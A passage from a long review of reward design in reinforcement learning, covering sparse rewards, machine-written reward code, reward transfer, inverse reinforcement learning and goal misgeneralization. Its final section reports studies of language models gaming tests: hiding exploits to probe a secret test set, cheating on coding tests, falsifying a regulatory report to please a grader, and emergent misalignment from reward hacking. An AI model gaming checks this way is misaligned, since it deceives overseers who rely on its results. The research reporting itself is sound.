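All four rewards in this comparison, including the dense one, came only at the end of the task. The dense reward gave partial credit for a flawed itinerary but nothing for a good search along the way. The agent therefore had to learn which searches helped from the final reward alone.

Wu and colleagues made the success-only reward usable by first training the models to imitate 1,198 successful runs by a larger model, which averaged about nine tool calls each. Without this training, the models produced a successful plan at most 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning then compared eight attempts at each request. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, fewer than 1% of these groups would contain a success to learn from. With a 6.9% chance, about 44% of groups would contain one, and with a 19.7% chance, about 83% would. These figures are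 rough because real requests vary in difficulty.

The mix of tasks mattered for the same reason. Even with the staged reward, the middle-sized model reached 25.9% when Wu and colleagues trained it only on hard requests, compared with 49.9% when they used a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. Choosing easier practice tasks is also a way for people to build in structure, but it doesn't change the reward.

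Training on the dense reward made the largest model worse at general-knowledge questions. Its average across seven question sets fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7%, while the semi-sparse reward raised it to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The average also fell, to 38.7%, when the model was rewarded only for success, so the density of the reward can't be the whole explanation.

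Pretraining can help robots in a similar way. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) had a model trained on robot data occasionally suggest directions of movement. The suggestions nudged the agent's actions early in training and stopped once its rewards began to improve. In several tasks, the agent needed less than half as much practice. Because the model's knowledge guided exploration, the designers did not have to build that knowledge into the reward.

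Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, used intermediate rewards to fine-tune a robot policy that had learned by imitation. Their method raised success rates by up to 56 percentage points on familiar kinds of task. It beat earlier reinforcement learning methods of fine-tuning, which rewarded only final success, by at most 5 points on those tasks and 10 on new ones. Most of the improvement therefore did not require intermediate rewards, although they helped more on unfamiliar tasks.

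Agents that start from nothing, however, can do much worse without intermediate rewards. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on twelve tasks in which a simulated robot arm moved or inserted objects. The agents succeeded 17% of the time when rewarded only for success, and 74% of the time with the benchmark's hand-written intermediate rewards. These tasks are much shorter than planning a holiday, so the length of a task seems to matter less than how often the untrained agent completes it.

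### Rewards written by machines

Where intermediate rewards do help, a person may no longer have to write them. Eureka (2023) has a language model write several reward functions in code from a description of the task. It trains an agent on each, keeps the best reward function and has the model improve it using statistics about each part of the reward. Lee and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards led to success 87% of the time on the twelve robot-arm tasks, more often than the hand-written ones.

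Statistics can't reveal everything that goes wrong. When Eureka was used to train a humanoid robot to push a package gently to a target, the robot threw it instead. To catch such failures, Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent uses a model that understands images to analyze videos of the trained robot. It divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each one and describes the failures, then rewrites the reward.

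In one round, the robot moved the package to its target by leaning on it with its torso. The system noted the weak hand contact and changed the code so that moving the package earned a reward only while both hands touched it. The robot succeeded at the task almost from the start, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the five rounds. Eureka scored 0.28 and the hand-written reward 0.08. Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 on this measure and Eureka 0.47, though their success rates were similar. Another language model gave the instruction-following scores, so they measure agreement between two AI systems at least as much as agreement with people.

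People still provided the simulator, the learning algorithm, the test of success and the instruction. For the package task, the instruction already listed the stages: walk towards the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. The system turned that list into numerical rewards and corrected them, which is the part that people do badly. This also took a lot of computation, since five rounds with eight candidate rewards require 40 training runs.

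In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), people supply even more of the reward. They provide a reward for the task and a reward for completing each subtask. The language model only adds terms for how the agent should behave, such as what order to do things in.

Machine-written rewards can also fail in familiar ways. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues repeatedly found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it at the basket. Yong and colleagues had a model estimate progress from images and rewarded the robot only when the estimate passed its previous maximum. This stops the robot from collecting rewards by undoing and repeating the same progress, but one falsely high estimate can block rewards for real progress later. If the estimates run 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the robot gets nothing more until an estimate passes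 0.9. They therefore removed isolated spikes. Estimating progress at every step would also have taken too much computing, so they used the estimates only for about the first 0.5% of training. After that, the robot was rewarded for being confident in its choice of action and for real success. The reward for success was weighted more heavily, which was meant to stop the robot from becoming confident in its mistakes.

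These systems weaken the claim that *people* must build long-term structure into the reward. Some of that structure now comes from a model that learned about packages and basketball from human writing and pictures. Whether it counts as hand-made depends partly on the definition, but the practical difference is large because a person can describe a new task in a sentence and let the model set the weights.

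### What would settle the question

An intermediate reward may lead the agent to its first successes, or it may help the agent learn which actions deserve credit once successes occur. Existing experiments don't separate these two effects. Researchers could do so by giving agents tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and adjusting their initial training so that all start with the same success rate, say 10%. Some agents would then learn from success alone, and others from a potential-based bonus or an ordinary reward for each stage, all with the same amount of computing.

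If agents rewarded only for success did as well as those given intermediate rewards at every task length, intermediate rewards would mainly make up for a lack of initial skill, and better pretraining would make them unnecessary. If they fell further behind on longer tasks, the problem would be credit assignment, which pretraining alone wouldn't solve. The TravelPlanner comparison suggests the first outcome, but only for tasks with around nine tool calls and models of up to 7 billion parameters. A fair test would also need tasks whose solutions don't appear in the pretraining data. Otherwise, agents might succeed only because people had already written down the intermediate steps.

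Experiments of this kind cannot cover tasks that last for years, because nobody can run thousands of ten-year attempts. An agent would have to learn such a task from shorter tasks, simulations or early signs of progress, and what it learned would need to still apply over the full ten years.

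## Does a reward keep its meaning when the task or setting changes?

Training on shorter tasks or simulations helps only if the reward still produces the intended behaviour when conditions change. The agent may meet new states, such as the lava that Alice never thought about. The dynamics may change, so that the same actions have different effects, as when a robot damages a leg. The designer may want a new task. Or everything may stay the same except the learning algorithm, for instance when engineers train a fresh agent on an old reward. In each case, the question here is what an agent learns if it trains on the old reward under the new conditions. (An agent may also change its aims even though the reward was right, which is a separate problem.)

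The five views lead to different expectations. If a well-chosen reward can express any goal, a correct reward should keep its meaning unless the task changes, because Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of histories, without reference to the environment. If step-by-step rewards can't express some goals, a reward may work in one environment and fail in another. If reward only shapes an agent's aims, a new algorithm may produce different aims from the same reward. Those who treat a reward as evidence of what its designer wants expect it to fail in settings where the designer never tested it, which is why they proposed inverse reward design. If agents form preferences from experience, a new setting may give them new preferences, although a general rule such as keeping energy near a set point could carry over.

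### One task in two buildings

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Their example amounts to two buildings, each with two rooms and a red and a blue button in every room. In the first building, red leaves the agent where it is and blue moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons do the opposite. The agent starts in either room at random, and the designer wants it to press red in room 1 and blue in room 2.

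In the first building, an agent that does this ends up in room 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2 works. In the second building, the same agent ends up in room 2 and stays there, so the designer has to reverse the rewards. No single reward works for both buildings, because it would have to make each room better than the other.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, here the room, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for other Markov rewards. In this example, a reward that also depends on the button solves the problem. The designer can give 1 for pressing red in room 1 or blue in room 2, and 0 otherwise.

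A designer who can list the environments in advance can test for such conflicts. Abel and colleagues' linear programming method extends to several environments by pooling the inequalities from all of them. They conclude that the designer needs to know exactly which environment the agent will be in. This requirement is a serious limitation for long tasks, since few people know what an agent's surroundings will be like in ten years.

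### The corridor with swapped buttons

The opposite mistake is to reward pressing a particular button when the designer cares about where the agent is. Suppose a corridor has five cells, with the goal in cell 5 at the right-hand end. The agent starts in cell 3 and makes ten button presses. The red button moves it one cell right and the blue button moves it one cell left. If it walks into an end wall, it stays where it is.

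One reward gives 1 for each press that leaves the agent in cell 5. Another gives 1 for each press of the red button. Somebody then swaps the buttons, so the red one moves the agent left.

| | Reward for being at the goal | Reward for pressing red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap, always red | 9 | 10 |
| Before the swap, always blue | 0 | 0 |
| After the swap, always red | 0 | 10 |
| After the swap, always blue | 9 | 0 |

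Before the swap, the best policy under both rewards is to press red every time. After the swap, a newly trained agent goes to the goal if it is rewarded for being there, and to the far end of the corridor if it is rewarded for pressing red. Someone who had watched an expert only in the original corridor couldn't tell which reward the expert was pursuing.

Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based bonuses leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, including the expert's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends an earlier result to much more general environments: even a complete record of how an expert behaves, with some randomness in its choices, cannot determine potential-based bonuses or the rewards for steps the expert never takes, though it determines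 the rest.

A bonus harmless in the original environment can become harmful in a new one. Suppose the designer's potential rises by 2 with each cell towards the goal. In the original corridor, pressing red in a middle cell earns a bonus of 2. If the learned reward attaches this bonus to the red button, an agent in the swapped corridor can stand against the wrong wall and collect 2 for every press, which is more than it would ever get at the goal. If the reward instead calculates the bonus from the cell the agent reaches, the bonuses still cancel and the best policy is still to go to the goal.

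### Separating the goal from the route

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the part of a reward that doesn't depend on the route. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks against each other. One is the agent's policy π. The other, the discriminator, looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the expert and not the agent:

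$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The agent's reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which equals *f* − log π(*a* | *s*), so the agent learns to take steps that look like the expert's. The discriminator then trains on the agent's new behaviour, and the two alternate. The function *h* has the form of a potential-based bonus and can absorb what the expert's behaviour reveals about the route. After training, engineers keep *g*, which depends only on the state, and use it to train an agent in the new environment.

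Fu and colleagues prove that *g* transfers to any dynamics under certain conditions. The expert's true reward must depend only on the state, the learned reward must reproduce the expert's behaviour, and all states in the training environment must be linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

If the corridor had no end walls and the agent had to move at every step, it would alternate between odd and even cells under every policy. An extra reward on even cells would add the same amount to every policy's return, so no demonstration could rule it out. In a new setting where the agent could stand still, that reward might lead it to settle on an even cell instead of the goal. The end walls prevent this because an agent that walks into one stays put, which breaks the alternation.

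Fu and colleagues also claim a converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong when rewards can depend on the next state, because a bonus calculated from the cell the agent actually reaches is harmless under any dynamics.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method by changing a maze and an agent's body. In the maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. It consistently reached the goal only when the method learned a reward that depended on the state alone. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which was now blocked.

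In the other test, a four-legged simulated robot learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Using the learned state-only reward, a new agent learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the expert before the damage scored −59. The learned reward therefore still encouraged forward movement after the robot's body changed, but it was less effective than the true reward.

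Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions. On a standard running task without transfer, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. The true reward in such tasks usually includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward can't represent.

### Which ambiguities matter

When several rewards fit the data, the ambiguity matters only if they lead to different results in the designer's intended use. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards each kind of data fails to distinguish, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it.

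| Data about the goal | What remains ambiguous | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Enough after the dynamics change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best behaviour | Anything that keeps the same actions best | Yes | No |
| Good but somewhat random behaviour | Potential-based bonuses, and how reward is divided among possible next states | Yes | No |
| Comparisons of short clips, with random mistakes | The reward for steps that can't happen | Yes | Only if no new kinds of step become possible |
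| Comparisons of short clips, without mistakes | Also, in some environments, the relative sizes of rewards | Not always | No |

Mistakes in people's choices help because their frequency indicates the strength of a preference. People who only slightly prefer one clip will choose the other fairly often, whereas perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of their preferences. An agent needs to know the sizes of rewards to weigh gambles.

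The second row includes an ambiguity: two rewards can produce the same behaviour before the dynamics change but differ afterwards. Suppose a button leads to a warm room or a cold room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 5 for the warm room and −3 for the cold one, so both produce the same behaviour. If the button later leads only to the cold room, pressing it still earns 1 under the first reward but earns −3 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, then wherever the dynamics have changed, the expected reward for an action could be any number and still fit the old behaviour.

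Even perfect comparisons don't solve the problem in the swapped corridor. Before the swap, no clip could show an agent pressing red in cell 3 and arriving in cell 2, so the data didn't constrain the reward for that step.

One remedy is to observe the expert in more than one environment. An expert who presses red in the original corridor and blue in the swapped one can't be pursuing a reward for pressing red. Earlier theorems showed that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ in the right way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that those theorems require perfect knowledge of the expert's policy.

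They show that a reward learned from limited data can fail in a new environment. In their example, an expert wants to be in state 1 rather than state 0, but its actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. Both environments pass the earlier test, yet a reward with the wrong sign, which favours state 0, fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where actions do control the state, an agent trained on this reward goes to state 0.

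Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. If two environments are different enough and the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour closely enough in both, the reward transfers to any dynamics. With one environment, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms that choose which environments to observe an expert in, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. These algorithms are useful when changing the environment costs less than hiring the expert, but if a task takes an expert ten years, even one extra demonstration may be impractical.

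### How experts write rewards

These theorems concern rewards inferred from data, but engineers still write many rewards by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

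Thirty people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to write a reward for this task. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the correct optimal policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had misstated the task.

One participant's reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. It worked with the food nearby, but with the food far away the best policy was to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 per step. This is because an agent has about a 73% chance of completing a three-step walk without becoming thirsty, but only a 39% chance on a nine-step walk. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but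 not thirsty was a bad idea.

Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was in isolation, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. This is one reason hand-written rewards fail at long-term goals, and the reward that sent the bicycle in circles had the same flaw. Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

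Booth and colleagues also tested whether good rewards stay good when the learning method changes. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate and 0.07 when they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.8. One reward produced about 94,000 steps without hunger over training at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

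Changing γ can change which policy is best, so that comparison mixes this effect with any change in how well the agent learns. Changing the learning rate, or switching algorithms at the same γ, cannot change the best policy. Across six pairs of algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, even though all 107 rewards in that test specified the task correctly in the easy layouts. A reward can therefore keep its meaning, in that its best policy stays the same, and still stop working because the new algorithm fails to find that policy.

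Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. Booth and colleagues count a reward as overfitted if the participant had tried and rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is a demanding standard for an hour's work, and all the results come from one toy task. But that task was much simpler than most real ones, and half of the participants still got it wrong.

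### Learned rewards and fresh agents

Learned rewards can also depend on the agent that was learning alongside them. Developers usually train a reward model and an agent together, with people comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour. If that agent does well, the reward may still not be good enough to train another one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch.

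Researchers using a simulated running task varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. With more training, the original agent did better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. The researchers attribute this to the skilled agent producing clips of mostly good behaviour, which teach the reward model little about bad behaviour. A new agent starts out clumsy and needs a reward that distinguishes a bad attempt from a slightly better one.

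A second experiment used two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data gave little information about the reward there, and the reward network sometimes mistakenly assigned high rewards to outside cells. Some new agents found these cells and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks fixed this, because they tended to overestimate the reward in different cells. All the new agents then did at least as well as the originals.

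McKinney and colleagues caution that the same fixes may not work on a larger scale. More training between comparisons also didn't cause significantly more failures in their small grid worlds. Still, the experiments show that a reward can fail even when the task and environment stay the same, because a new agent visits different states from the old one. The results support the view that a learned reward is evidence about the goal only in the situations its training data cover.

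A reward network can also rely on a pattern that holds in training only by coincidence. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network that closely matched the true reward in its training grid but had learned a different rule. In a modified grid, it would have led the agent towards an object that destroyed the goal.

### Recent tests on new tasks

There is no reason to expect a fixed reward for opening a drawer to help with closing a door. Systems designed for new tasks therefore either take the instruction as an input or write a new reward for each task.

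Reward models for language take the first approach, since they score an answer to whatever prompt the user wrote. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 cases in which the prompt made only one of several answers appropriate. The best model picked that answer 49% of the time. The cases tested whether a model could adjust to different preferences. Most benchmarks don't test this because they assume everyone likes the same answers.

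Other results are less discouraging. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes current reward models' ability to generalise as very limited, but it cites an experiment in which translating the prompts into other languages lowered accuracy only from 72.3% to 70.3%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that models scored about 20 points lower on its new human-written prompts than on an older benchmark. Its designers also made the new test harder, so novelty may account for only part of the drop.

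Robot reward models estimate progress on a task from images. *RoboValue* (2026) tested several on familiar goals with either an unfamiliar robot or unfamiliar surroundings. On one measure of how well they tracked progress, RoboFAC-7B scored 27 with unfamiliar robots and 6 in unfamiliar surroundings, while ProcVLM-2B scored 54 and 46. How well a reward transfers therefore depends heavily on the model and on what changes.

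*RoboScape-R* (2025) compared several kinds of reward in a new scene. A reward calculated from the simulator's physical state still worked, as did one from a model trained on a large amount of data to predict what happens next. A smaller reward network that had never seen the scene gave meaningless numbers. Of the policies trained earlier on these rewards, only the one trained with the predictive model completed the task in the new scene. The policy trained on the physical-state reward failed, even though that reward still worked there.

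Eureka writes separate reward code for each task. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This result shows that the method of writing rewards transfers between tasks, but it gives little evidence about whether any single reward does. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average candidate reward from this method fails and that engineers need several runs to find a good one.

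Yong and colleagues tested their rewards on two kinds of unfamiliar task, and almost all of the reported gain came from one of them. The rewards added about 10 points when the robot had to find an object by its use, such as something to sit on, but only about 1 point when it had to find one by comparison, such as the largest apple. The robot practised both tasks and received a reward for real success, so somebody still had to supply a correct test of success for each.

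### What would settle the question

Most of these tests change several things at once or score the reward model without training an agent on it. A better experiment would keep the reward fixed, change only one of the states, the dynamics, the instruction or the algorithm, and train new agents from scratch. Researchers would score these agents by the designer's objective and compare them with agents trained on the true reward under the same conditions. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether poor scores came from a bad reward or a hard environment.

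The test cases should include failures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that if every recording shows steady success, a model can score well by measuring how much time has passed. Researchers could also choose prompts on which two reward models disagree most and ask a judge which is right, as Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*.

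Experiments should also vary the number of training environments. If rewards learned in two, four and eight environments produced results steadily closer to those of the true reward, ambiguity about the reward would be the main problem, and more varied evidence would reduce it. If agents still failed when they met new kinds of state, designers would need agents that recognise when a reward no longer applies. If the reward's optimal policy was correct in every environment but some algorithms failed to find it, the problem would be in the learning process.

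Researchers would also need to vary the length of the task, because small errors in a reward accumulate, and a reward that passes every test on short tasks may still fail on a long one. A mistaken bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.1 over ten steps, which hardly matters beside a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Over 1,000 steps, without discounting, it adds up to 10, so an agent can earn as much by ignoring the goal as by reaching it.

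## Do trained agents hold on to the goals they were rewarded for?

To test an agent's goals, researchers freeze its weights, place it in a new environment and observe what it pursues. Training a new agent on the old reward tests the reward instead. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the reward in training. If it acts incompetently, its skills have failed to carry over to the new environment.

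### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave agents a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They trained the agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall, and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

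An agent that runs right will collect many coins by accident, so coin-collection rates need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' comparison suggests that their agents may have been slightly attracted to the coin, since they missed it a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

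When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it. The coin's position only had to vary enough in training that running to the end stopped being a perfect strategy.

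### Why a correct reward was not enough

The reward in CoinRun was right. It would have given nothing to an agent that ran past the coin. But in training no agent could finish a level without getting the coin, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same return every time. The reward therefore could not favour one aim over the other, and the outcome depended on which of them the network learned more easily. (The limits of Markov rewards aren't to blame either, because a reward for touching a coin needs no memory.)

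This is the reverse of reward hacking, because the CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward that matched the designer's objective.

A few revealing levels may not be enough to correct the agent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) scale returns from 0 to 1 and assume that revealing levels make up at most a fraction ε of training. They prove that a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can then come within ε of the best possible average return. For example, if 2% of the training levels have moved coins and an agent that always runs right picks up 55% of those coins by accident, it still collects 98% + 2% × 55% = 99.1% of all coins, so correcting it would add less than one percentage point.

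In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of levels to be revealing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds and found that ordinary training went wrong in two of them until about 10% of levels were revealing, while 1% was enough in the third. Designers therefore can't rely on the same share working in every environment.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

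$$\text{regret}(\pi, \text{level}) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \text{level}) - V(\pi, \text{level})$$

Here *V* is a policy's expected return in that level. An agent that runs past coins has no regret in ordinary levels but high regret in levels where the coin has moved. A program that keeps picking the highest-regret levels will fill training with levels where the coin has moved, until the agent learns to go to the coin. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

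The most advanced version worked even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it relied on a program that calculated each level's best return exactly. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the three worlds. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which are the situations a designer is least likely to have thought about. Alice, for example, had not thought about the lava her robot encountered.

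Armstrong and colleagues used an approach closer to inverse reward design. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and formed two hypotheses about what the old reward had been for, either the coin or the right-hand end. A person then looked at two pictures and picked the one that showed success. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time. A cautious version that pursued the average of both hypotheses without asking anyone got it 65.4% of the time. The algorithm is proprietary, Armstrong's company has an interest in it, and this is one test in one game. Still, the result suggests that a single answer from a person can resolve an ambiguity in the reward.

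### Which aim an agent picks up

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to pick up than the intended goal, or that come up more often. Their clearest example of the second kind is a maze with keys and chests. Agents are rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was always worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes they got stuck trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were carrying.

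The agents received a reward only for the final result, with no bonus for keys. They still learned to treat getting keys, a useful step, as something like a goal, and kept pursuing it after it had stopped being useful. Leaving out a bonus for taking the queen in chess removes one source of this mistake, but an agent can still learn to overvalue queens on its own.

An agent may not even have one consistent proxy. PPO trains a policy together with a "critic" that estimates the value of each situation. In CoinRun the critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no clear difference between levels with and without a coin there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had learned something like "move right", while the critic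 had learned something like "be at the wall". This complicates Byrnes's picture of an agent that acts on its learned estimates of value, although he has in mind agents that plan, which these did not.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goals from habits by asking whether a path looks more like that of an agent heading for a target or of a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, their method gave a path that led efficiently to the wrong cell a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route got 0.07. They built those paths by hand, and the calculation takes too much computation for a game like CoinRun, so "move right" could still be a habit there rather than a goal.

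Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the causes on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage with a new target, which sometimes shared a colour or shape with the first. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

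The agents' choices between objects were fairly consistent, although they had never had to make such choices before. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted each choice from the difference between the two objects' scores, much as a reward model does. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the object with the higher score was the more popular one.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses attracted them most. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line and then offered them a yellow gem or a red line, the agents chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Which feature agents follow seems to depend on details of the images and the network whose effects a designer would struggle to predict without testing.

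The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. Agents went on valuing features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned little about the second target's new feature. For example, an agent that already heads for crosses will find a black cross without paying attention to its color, so it learns little about black from the reward. In such cases, swapping the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

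This is good evidence that reward influences an agent's goals but doesn't fully determine them, since two agents trained on the same two rewards in a different order can end up with different goals. But the evidence comes from 8 × 8 mazes. Language models also go through several stages of training, but nobody has shown that the same rules govern what they learn.

### Cheating on tests

Most of the recent cases of reward hacking involve language models. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret test set. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

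Cheating of this kind could come from a wish for reward, from a narrower aim such as making tests pass, or from a habit that training happened to strengthen. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give some evidence for the habit explanation. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They then tested it on coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution could not pass. On one set of these problems, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

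They also gave copies of the model "character training" first, which taught them a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on the coding problems. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during the later training did not reduce the cheating.

Written tasks gave a different result. In one, the model had to write a thank-you note, and the prompt revealed that the grader would count words such as "grateful". The copies with character training still exploited such graders less often than the original model did. A model that sought reward for its own sake should have exploited these graders too, since the prompt revealed how to do so. The result fits better with a habit tied to coding tasks. Alternatively, the training may have created a more general tendency to cheat, which the constitution suppressed wherever the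 new rewards didn't apply.

Højmark and colleagues have stronger evidence that hacking can develop into a broader tendency to follow a grader's preferences. They used their method to instil opposite beliefs about a grader in two models that another group had trained to hack, and measured how far each model's coding style followed the grader's supposed preferences. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points before the hacking training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The result is informative because the style choices, such as which kind of loop to use, were harmless, and the models had no reason to prefer one except that they believed the grader did.

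They found the same sensitivity in o3's late checkpoint on a second honesty test, where the model could finish its task only by falsifying a regulatory report. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, but without any planted beliefs, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts and chose their final action to satisfy the grader in about 40%. In one hand-picked case, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader.

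There is also evidence from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, where suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader during training changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. At least some trained policies therefore contain a representation of the grader and use it, which Turner's account allows for but does not predict.

Rewarding a model for exploits may also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on overt reward hacking had this effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report some emergent misalignment outside a company's production training. They have released their models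 and data.

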